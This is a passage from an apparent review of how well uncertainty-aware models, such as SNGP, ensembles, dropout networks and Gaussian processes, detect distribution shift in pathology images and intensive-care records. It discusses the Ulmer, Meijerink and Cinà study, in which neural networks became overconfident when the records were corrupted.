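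The result was very different for images of the same disease from a second source. After training on images of protein deposits in brain tissue from one collection, SNGP scored 0.448 on images from another, and the ordinary network scored 0.464. Neither model was less confident about the new source. This may not be a fault if they were equally accurate on both sources, but the study doesn't report accuracy or ECE for the new one. We can therefore infer little from the success with foreign tissue about calibration at another hospital, where the tissue is usually the same but the staining or scanner differs.

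Evidence on patient records is even scarcer. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, predicted deaths in intensive care from 588 features derived from patients' measurements, using two databases of about 21,000 and 38,000 stays. To imitate errors in the records, they multiplied one randomly chosen feature by factors from 10 to 10,000 and checked whether the models' predictions became less certain.

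Most of the neural networks, including ordinary ensembles and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, became more confident as the error grew, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. The result agrees with the proof by Hein and colleagues that the confidence of ReLU networks approaches 1 far from the training data. The networks also failed to detect most real groups of patients left out of training, such as people admitted for planned treatment.

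A GP classifier with an RBF kernel should become less certain about a record with an extreme value. Ulmer and colleagues tried to include GPs in their comparison, but the method could not handle the full datasets and did not reach useful solutions on smaller samples.
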